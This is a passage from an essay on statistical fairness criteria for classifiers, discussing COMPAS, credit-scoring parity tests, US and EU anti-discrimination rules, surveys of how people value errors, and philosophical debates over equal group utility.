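The effect of that excess on utility depends on the utility table. If a wrong "risky" rating has a utility of −100 and every other result has a utility of zero, African-American defendants are 10.8 units worse off on average. No table with a range of 100 can produce a gap above 20. These figures are based on the assumptions that the rating is the decision, although in Broward County a judge decides, and that anyone charged with an offence committed it.

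### Testing one condition at a time

In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) present a related test for lenders that covers each parity condition separately. They write every condition in the form "A is independent of B given C". For equalized odds, A is the prediction, B is the group and C is the outcome. The auditor makes a two-by-two table of A and B for each value of C, computes a chi-squared statistic for each table and adds up the statistics.

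Applied to the COMPAS counts for African-American and Caucasian defendants, this method gives:

| Condition | Equalities tested | χ² | Value that chance exceeds once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint independence | 3 | 168 | 16.3 |
| Base-rate parity | 1 | 49 | 10.8 |
| Equalized odds | 2 | 123 | 13.8 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 153 | 10.8 |
| Sufficiency | 2 | 18 | 13.8 |

Joint independence consists of three equalities, one for base-rate parity and two for equalized odds. The equalized odds test is therefore the part of the equal confusion test that a classifier can pass whatever the base rates are, but COMPAS fails it by a wide margin.

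COMPAS also fails sufficiency here, though much more narrowly. Among defendants it rated risky, 35% of African-Americans and 24% of Caucasians reoffended. This gap could arise even if each score were equally reliable for both groups, because the audit merges all scores from 5 to 10, and a group with a larger share of its members near 10 would have a higher merged reoffending rate.

Hurlin and colleagues also look for the variables that cause a model to fail the test. For each possible value of a variable such as job tenure, they assign that value to every applicant, rerun the model and recalculate the test statistic. If any value brings the statistic below the critical level, the variable is a "candidate" for causing the failure. They reason that several variables that seem neutral can together reveal an applicant's sex, and that fixing one of them can prevent this.

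In parity tests on a database of retail borrowers, the models that used gender directly failed. Most models without it passed on every measure, but some highly non-linear ones still failed, and training settings strongly affected the result. Fixing a single candidate variable could be enough for a model to pass, without retraining it or reducing its predictive performance.

Fixing a variable at a very favourable value could lead the model to approve everyone, which would satisfy demographic parity but make the model useless. Hurlin and colleagues guard against this by comparing fairness and performance together. Trying many values until one passes can also produce a pass by chance, so a fresh sample is a better test of the repaired model. Hurlin and colleagues used separate training and test samples for a second, larger dataset.

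Lenders do not know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem that Hurlin and colleagues call "selective labels". They therefore cannot fill in the four-cell table that the COMPAS audit used, but they can still run a version of the equal confusion test on the three results of the reduced setting: repaid, defaulted and rejected.

### Sampling error

Samples from two groups will differ even when the groups have identical distributions. Suppose a lender's results are the same for both groups, with 40% approved repayers, 10% approved defaulters, 10% rejected repayers and 40% rejected defaulters. If an auditor samples 100 people from each group, the distance between the samples will average about 0.09. With 10,000 people from each, it will average about 0.009. Under a limit of 0.05, a lender that treats both groups alike would therefore fail most small audits.

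The COMPAS sample is large enough to avoid this problem. The 20-point difference in correct low-risk ratings has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 23 points, and the total variation distance is at least as large as that difference.

For utility, Fadina and Schmidt offer the interval bound in Proposition 9, which gives the worst case only if neither weight in the reduced formula is negative. Their mortgage example does not meet this condition because its weights are 150,000 and −30,000.

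Suppose the bank in that example estimated its shares from 1,000 applicants in each group. The estimated gap is 6,000, and each share has a margin of error between 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points. Proposition 9 as printed gives an upper bound of about 12,700. The negative weight requires reversing the choice of selection rates, which raises the bound to about 15,600. The college example with student debt has the same problem because its second weight is also negative, at −60,000.

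Both bounds are looser than necessary because they allow every estimate to be wrong in the most damaging direction at once. An auditor with individual records can instead assign each applicant the value of their result and compare the two groups' averages. For the same bank, this gives a 95% interval of about 1,100 to 10,900. This method also handles negative weights without special treatment. The interval bound is more useful when an auditor has only published rates and their margins of error, or when the ranges come from expert judgment.

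Fadina and Schmidt also warn that comparing only similar applicants makes the samples smaller and the intervals wider, and that records spanning many years may not come from one stable population.

### What employers and lenders check

The best-known check in American practice is the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum of 80% for the ratio of selection rates. The equalized odds lender narrowly missed this minimum. Federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related.

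The rule is easy to apply, but its ratio ignores sample size. If an employer hires six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 67%, although chance often produces such a difference. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 82% of another passes with a ratio of 91%, yet it refuses the second group 1.8 times as often as the first. Hurlin and colleagues argue that formal tests should replace such rules of thumb.

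If a low-risk rating counts as selection, COMPAS fails the four-fifths rule for race, because African-American defendants receive that rating 76% as often as Caucasian defendants. It passes for sex, because men receive the rating 87% as often as women.

The other common check compares error rates across groups, as ProPublica did for COMPAS and Anterior for its insurance software. Passing this check, like satisfying equalized odds, can still leave a utility gap between groups wherever base rates differ.

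#### American rules in hiring

In law, a practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still contains a disparate-impact provision for employment, but the federal government now rejects how its own agencies have applied it. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion by its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion specifically rejects the Uniform Guidelines.

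Under the opinion, an employer has to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose. Anyone challenging the practice must prove that it directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less inequality. A failed four-fifths check alone would not meet either requirement.

Other agencies have followed. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Office of Personnel Management dropped its references to the Uniform Guidelines effective July 31, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact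 Guidance* describes the proposal as under White House review.

The EEOC has also removed its guidance on adverse impact in hiring algorithms from its website. The National Law Review points out that removing guidance does not repeal a statute. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, so workers can still bring private claims. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* reports that the EEOC's enforcement plan shifts the agency's attention to intentional discrimination. Employers now have less reason than a year ago to fear a federal investigation over a selection-rate ratio, but about as much reason to fear a private lawsuit.

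#### American rules in lending

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from its regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stated that the act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The same rule, effective July 21, 2026, prohibits lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

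Disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans under some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The CFPB's rule therefore matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

Fair lending rules face legal challenges from both sides. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over its fair lending rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second challenge to the rule. Mortgage lenders are challenging a New Jersey rule that goes the other way, arguing that it forces them towards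 race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, approved in 2024, regulates software that assesses people's creditworthiness without first requiring proof of an unequal result. It classes this software as high-risk because, in a passage Hurlin and colleagues quote, such systems "may lead to discrimination of persons or groups". The classification itself does not specify a parity condition, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, or a tolerable gap. Hurlin and colleagues see a lack of tools for measuring discrimination systematically, and offer their tests to lenders and supervisors for that purpose.

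### Passing the check with a large gap

The lender that satisfies demographic parity has a ratio of 100% under the four-fifths rule, the best possible score, despite its utility gap of 21 units. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 applicants from each group, and the lender approved 500 in each, of whom 450 repay in the comparison group and 300 in the protected group. Hurlin and colleagues' test of demographic parity gives a statistic of zero, although the 95% interval for the utility gap is about 16 to 26 units. The three-result version of the equal confusion test detects the difference, with a statistic of 120. A value above 13.8 would occur by chance in only one in a thousand audits. The college with equal admission rates would also pass the four-fifths rule, despite its gap of 27,200.

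The check can even identify the wrong group as better off. If the lender approved 62% of the protected group and half of those borrowers defaulted, the group would average 18.6 units. The comparison group, with 50% approved and 90% of those repaying, would still average 43. An auditor comparing selection rates would conclude that the lender favoured the protected group.

This pattern is plausible wherever lenders market bad loans to a particular group. Rouzer reports that some lenders target women with predatory products such as subprime loans, and that Black women are especially likely to receive them. A selection-rate check counts each of those loans as an approval.

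A system can also fail the check without a utility gap. In an earlier example, a lender approved 50% of one group and 36% of another, and everyone approved in the second group repaid. Both groups averaged 36 units of utility, but the ratio of their approval rates is 72%, which fails the check. Approving more of the second group in order to pass would help that group only if the additional borrowers had more than a 29% chance of repaying.

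## What the condition assumes and whether equal group utility is the right aim

Joint independence gives two groups the same utility only if the same utility table applies to both, only the outcome and the decision affect a person's utility, and the records are accurate. In the worked case, 40% of each group get a loan and repay it, 10% get one and default, and both groups average 36 units of utility. Small changes to this case show what happens when one of these premises fails.

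| What differs for the protected group | Its utility | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 0 |
| A default costs 80 units instead of 40 | 32 | 4 |
| Higher interest cuts the value of a repaid loan from 100 to 80 | 28 | 8 |
| Staff turn down a random quarter of the people the classifier approves | 27 | 9 |
| Half of the recorded defaults were really repayments | 43 | −7 |

An auditor who compared the classifier's predictions with the recorded outcomes would find perfect parity in every row.

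A default could easily harm one group more, for instance if its members have fewer savings. Fadina and Schmidt note that differences in wealth would make utilities depend on the group, and leave the problem to later work. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that the same resources do not give everyone the same ability to live as they choose. When the groups' utility tables differ, joint independence can prevent equal utility. To bring the protected group back to 36 units without changing its share of repaid loans, the lender would have to cut the group's share of defaults from 10% to 5%, and the groups' results would no longer match.

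Auditing the final decisions is a simple fix for the problem in the row about staff. The one in the row about interest is harder to fix because the decision and the outcome are the same in both groups and only the terms differ. An auditor would also need to record the terms of each loan.

In the last row, the protected group has an advantage that the records don't show. But 90% of its approved applicants actually repaid, compared with 80% in the comparison group, so the lender may have been holding the protected group to a higher standard. The figure of 43 also assumes that a false record of default does no harm. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* describes how such records could arise if lenders tolerate late payment more readily from men than from women. A woman wrongly recorded as a defaulter may struggle to borrow again. If this hurts her as much as a real default would,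 her group's utility is 36 after all.

### Accurate records of an unfair world

Even accurate records can reflect discrimination. Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, compare observed outcomes with outcomes in an imagined "fair world" without prejudice. In their example, a model uses the number of languages a person speaks and whether the person is religious to predict who will earn a PhD. All six combinations of these features are equally common. In the observed world, bias in academia keeps many religious people from applying.

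| Languages spoken | Non-religious, both worlds | Religious, fair world | Religious, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Two | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Three | 4% | 3% | 2% |

Suppose the model selects everyone who speaks at least two languages. In the fair world, 2% of each group would be selected and earn a PhD, the base rates would match, and joint independence would hold. In the observed world, 2% of one group and 1% of the other are selected and earn a PhD, so the same decisions violate joint independence. Applying the condition therefore requires choosing which world's outcomes to use, and records exist only for the observed world.

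To select these people using the observed probabilities, the model needs a cut-off of 2% for non-religious people and 1% for religious people. Separate cut-offs work here because the bias did not change the order of people within either group. Favier and Calders prove that several common assumptions in fairness research imply that bias preserves this order, but they doubt that real bias always does. For example, a hiring model that favours men might rank a man whose CV refers to him as "he" above one who writes "I" because the first man's sex is easier to detect, and no choice of cut-offs for men and women would correct that.

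### Similar applicants and overlapping groups

As an earlier example showed, joint independence among similar applicants does not guarantee equal utility for whole groups. The full results for such a case show that joint independence itself fails overall. Each type of applicant gets the same results in both groups, but 60% of the comparison group and only 40% of the protected group are strong applicants:

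| Result | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Approved, defaults | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average utility | 66 | 6 | 42 | 30 |

The 12-unit gap is the 20-percentage-point difference in the share of strong applicants times the 60-unit difference between strong and weak applicants. Fadina and Schmidt would find no disadvantage here because they compare only similar people.

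Whether equal group utility is the right aim depends on why the protected group has fewer strong applicants. Scantamburlo and colleagues describe conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates only among people who share certain "legitimate" features, such as the size of the loan they want. A credit rating lowered by earlier discrimination is much less clearly legitimate. An auditor who keeps adding features can explain away almost any gap in selection rates.

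Joint independence can also hold for sex and for race separately but fail for their combinations, as with the classifier from Kearns and colleagues that selects only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common and the outcome is a coin toss unrelated to either attribute, each pairing of prediction and outcome has a probability of 25% among men, women, black people and white people. Each of these groups averages 15 units under the running table, but black men and white women average 30 units while black women and white men get 0.

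Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no attributes already produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues found that the main obstacle is computation, not the amount of data. They proved that finding a violation is as hard as a learning problem that no efficient method can be expected to solve in every case. But ordinary learning methods often work well enough in practice. On a dataset about crime in American communities, Kearns and colleagues trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across all the groups that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define.

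An imperfect classifier cannot achieve parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup that it treats worse than everyone else. Someone therefore has to decide which subgroups matter. This choice matters in practice because, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common methods for making classifiers fairer often achieve parity for each attribute separately but leave substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

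### Asking people what errors cost them

Researchers have assumed most of the utility tables in this field. Studies that ask people how they value correct and incorrect results are more common in medicine, especially in cancer screening, where the errors are false alarms and missed cancers.

For *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,018 UK adults. Each participant made nine choices between two screening programmes and no screening. The descriptions gave the expected number of deaths, false alarms, missed cancers and other results among 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people put on each result.

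One missed cancer weighed roughly ten times as much as one false alarm, but the two had a similar influence on choices, at 20–25% each, because the programmes produced hundreds of false alarms and at most 50 missed cancers. Deaths had the most influence, at 41–44%.

People's preferences differed widely. About two thirds cared mainly about preventing deaths, and the model predicted that they would probably choose screening even if it brought only harms. Around a quarter weighed benefits against harms. The study is poorly suited to finding differences between ethnic groups, because 88% of the participants were white and only 23 were Black.

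Such disagreement undermines the theorem only if it makes the groups' average values differ. Suppose some people lose 40 units from a default and others lose 80. If the people who lose 80 make up 25% of the comparison group and 75% of the protected group, the comparison group in the worked case averages 35 units and the protected group averages 33. The gap is only 2 units because few people default.

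There is better evidence that the people affected and the people who decide have different values. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 75 patients and 50 professionals could choose a bowel scan that detected 10 percentage points more cancers but gave more false alarms. Patients typically accepted the scan until the share of healthy people correctly cleared fell by 85 points, and professionals until it fell by 25. When 0.2% of those screened have cancer, these limits correspond to about 4,250 and 1,250 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. A utility table written by doctors could therefore misjudge a screening programme's value to patients.

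People's answers also depend heavily on what they are asked. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* found that people would accept 205 extra false positives to save one life. It compares this with about 48 in an experiment on breast cancer screening and a survey in which 37% of women would tolerate 10,000. The cancers and methods differed, but a range this wide makes any single figure hard to trust.

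The actual harm from an error may also vary between populations. According to *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, two European studies found psychological effects three years after a false alarm, whereas an American study found that the anxiety was gone within a year.

In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 people to judge a fictional social media platform's moderation decisions about 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants could use any number they liked to express how strongly they agreed or disagreed. Participants seemed to mind more when the platform wrongly moderated a harmless post than when it failed to detect hate speech. However, they were ordinary users, not the people who wrote the posts or the targets of the hate.

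To compare participants, Lammerts and colleagues divided each person's answers by that person's largest answer and multiplied by 100. This preserves the ratios between each person's answers but removes differences in how much people care overall. If every error hurt one group twice as much as the other, the groups' scaled answers would be identical. Choice experiments have a similar limitation, because they show which trade-offs people would make but not how strongly they would feel a loss. Such surveys can reveal that groups rank errors differently, but they cannot confirm that a default is equally bad for both.

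People seem to have preferences consistent enough to measure. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), a program estimated how ten people weighed different errors, and each person then answered 15 new questions. For nine of the ten, the estimates matched more than 85% of the answers.

### When unequal groups are a sign of injustice

People could accept the same utility table and still disagree about whether a gap in utility between groups is unfair. One view is that it is wrong in itself for one group to fare worse when its members have done nothing to deserve it. Another is that unequal base rates often result from past injustice, and that a lender who bases decisions on those rates prolongs the injustice.

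In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi examine the argument that injustice justifies demographic parity. They distinguish two sources of difference between groups. Measurement bias makes records of people's abilities inaccurate. "Life's bias" is everything after birth that turns equal potential into unequal abilities. An example would be women repaying loans less often because more of them are single parents.

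Theories of justice disagree about when life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality that people aren't responsible for. Rawls accepted inequalities due to talent and motivation, provided that social class doesn't influence them and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Others hold that some advantages are never unjust, such as those children gain from bedtime stories. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi add that luck egalitarians and followers of Rawls would both consider the present-day United States very unjust.

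This suggests that demographic parity should be imposed exactly when groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has caused the difference between them. The paper rejects this rule using two invented cases.

In one example, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in the green group to live near polluting factories, so their children more often develop a severe disorder before birth. A therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines. A perfectly accurate test identifies who needs the therapy. Green mothers get it more often, which violates demographic parity, but nobody has a complaint about the test because every child gets the better option, and changing any decision would harm someone without helping anyone else.

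The case is also an argument against imposing equal group utility. Suppose a healthy life is worth 100 units and a life with migraines 90, and that 10% of green children and 2% of orange children need the therapy. If only those children are treated, the green group averages 99 units and the orange group 99.8. To close the gap without leaving any child ill, doctors would have to give 8% of the orange group a therapy they don't need.

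A defender of equal utility can reply that the gap is evidence of an injustice, and that cleaning up the factories would close it without hurting any child. I see no answer to this in the case, which concerns only what the test should do.

In the other case, a system sends rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in the suburbs, and neither has suffered any injustice. A system that saves as many people as possible sends most drones to the city, where each flight is more likely to succeed. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi think fairness still requires equal chances of rescue, because nobody deserves a lower chance for living in a suburb. Since a rescue is worth the same to everyone, equal chances give the groups equal utility, so this is an argument for equal group utility that does not depend on past injustice.

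Equality could mean saving far fewer people here. Suppose 50 people are in danger in each area, 50 flights are available, and a flight saves someone 80% of the time in the city and 20% in the suburbs. Sending every drone to the city saves 40 people. Giving both groups an equal chance of being saved requires 10 flights to the city and 40 to the suburbs, which saves 8 people in each area, or 16 in total. The authors accept that the right policy is a compromise between fairness and the number of lives saved.

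### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most statistical criteria cannot be necessary for fairness, because an obviously fair predictor can violate them. Everyone receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms at random. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor predicts heads if the label is above 50%. Room A happens to contain 12 coins labelled 75% and 8 labelled 12.5%. Room B contains 10 labelled 60% and 10 labelled 40%. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, the results are:

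| Result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, lands heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, lands tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, lands tails | 7 | 6 |

Half the coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. The predictor still violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, including demographic parity and equal error rates, and satisfies only calibration. Joint independence also fails. If heads means repaying a loan and a prediction of heads means receiving one, the average payoff is 39 units in one room and 22 in the other. Hedden maintains that adding payoffs would not make the predictor unfair, because its predictions depend only on each person's coin, not on the room.

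The best reply is that before the draw, everyone had the same chance of getting each coin and each room, and so the same expected utility of 30.5 units. The gap exists only because of a draw that would sort these 40 coins into the rooms this way about once in 138 billion attempts. Anyone who found such rooms would reasonably suspect another cause. Differences between races or sexes are not the result of a single unlucky draw.

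Hedden acknowledges that real groups differ from the rooms and that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. He claims only that the violation is not itself unfair. The fault may lie in society or in how people use the predictions, and the remedy may lie there too. For example, a city whose congestion charge burdens poorer drivers most could keep the charge and cut their income tax.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label describes a person's own probability, like the bias of a single coin, while most predictions about people rely on data about others. Nobody can learn a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer by observing that person's life repeatedly, so researchers follow perhaps 1,000 similar people and assign the resulting rate to each of them. Viganò and colleagues argue that this conflicts with a person's right to be treated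 as an individual, and that fairness may then require further conditions, such as equalized odds.

Their objection shows that the coin example does not settle the question for lending or criminal justice. It is weaker against another version of Hedden's argument, which starts with any calibrated predictor of real behaviour and assigns people to the rooms at random. In that version, the predictions may wrong individuals, but not because they are in room B.

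*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) warns against generalizing from single examples in either direction, because unequal calibration can be unfair in one setting and acceptable in another. According to *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), philosophers have found few statistical criteria that might be necessary for fairness and none that is sufficient.

### Alternatives to equality

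A different objection to equal group utility is that a decision maker can achieve it by making people worse off, as some of the simulated lenders did. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* sets out several other aims. Suppose a lender can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 30 |
| B | 44 | 38 |
| C | 35 | 35 |

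An egalitarian rule selects C, although both groups would be better off under B. Maximin, the rule associated with Rawls, selects B because it gives the worse-off group the most. Prioritarianism multiplies the lower group average by a number above 1, then adds the other group's average. It selects A if that number is below 2.25 and B if it is higher. Sufficientarianism requires only that each group reach some minimum. A minimum of 32 units, for example, would allow B or C.

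Each alternative has a drawback. Maximin allows almost any loss to the better-off group for a tiny gain to the worse-off group. Prioritarianism needs a weight that nobody knows how to set, and its formula counts a minority's average utility as heavily as the majority's, whatever their sizes. Under sufficientarianism, inequalities above the minimum don't matter.

Egalitarians also have a good reply to the objection about policy C. They can hold that inequality is always bad in one respect without thinking it outweighs everything else, and so choose B themselves. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reason this way about the drones.

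All of these rules require a known utility table, whereas joint independence does not. But joint independence rules out only comparative complaints, which are about being treated worse than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses these as well as non-comparative complaints, which are about being treated badly regardless of how others fare. If a default were worth −600 units in the worked case, neither group could say that the lender had favoured the other, but both would have good reason to object to the loans.
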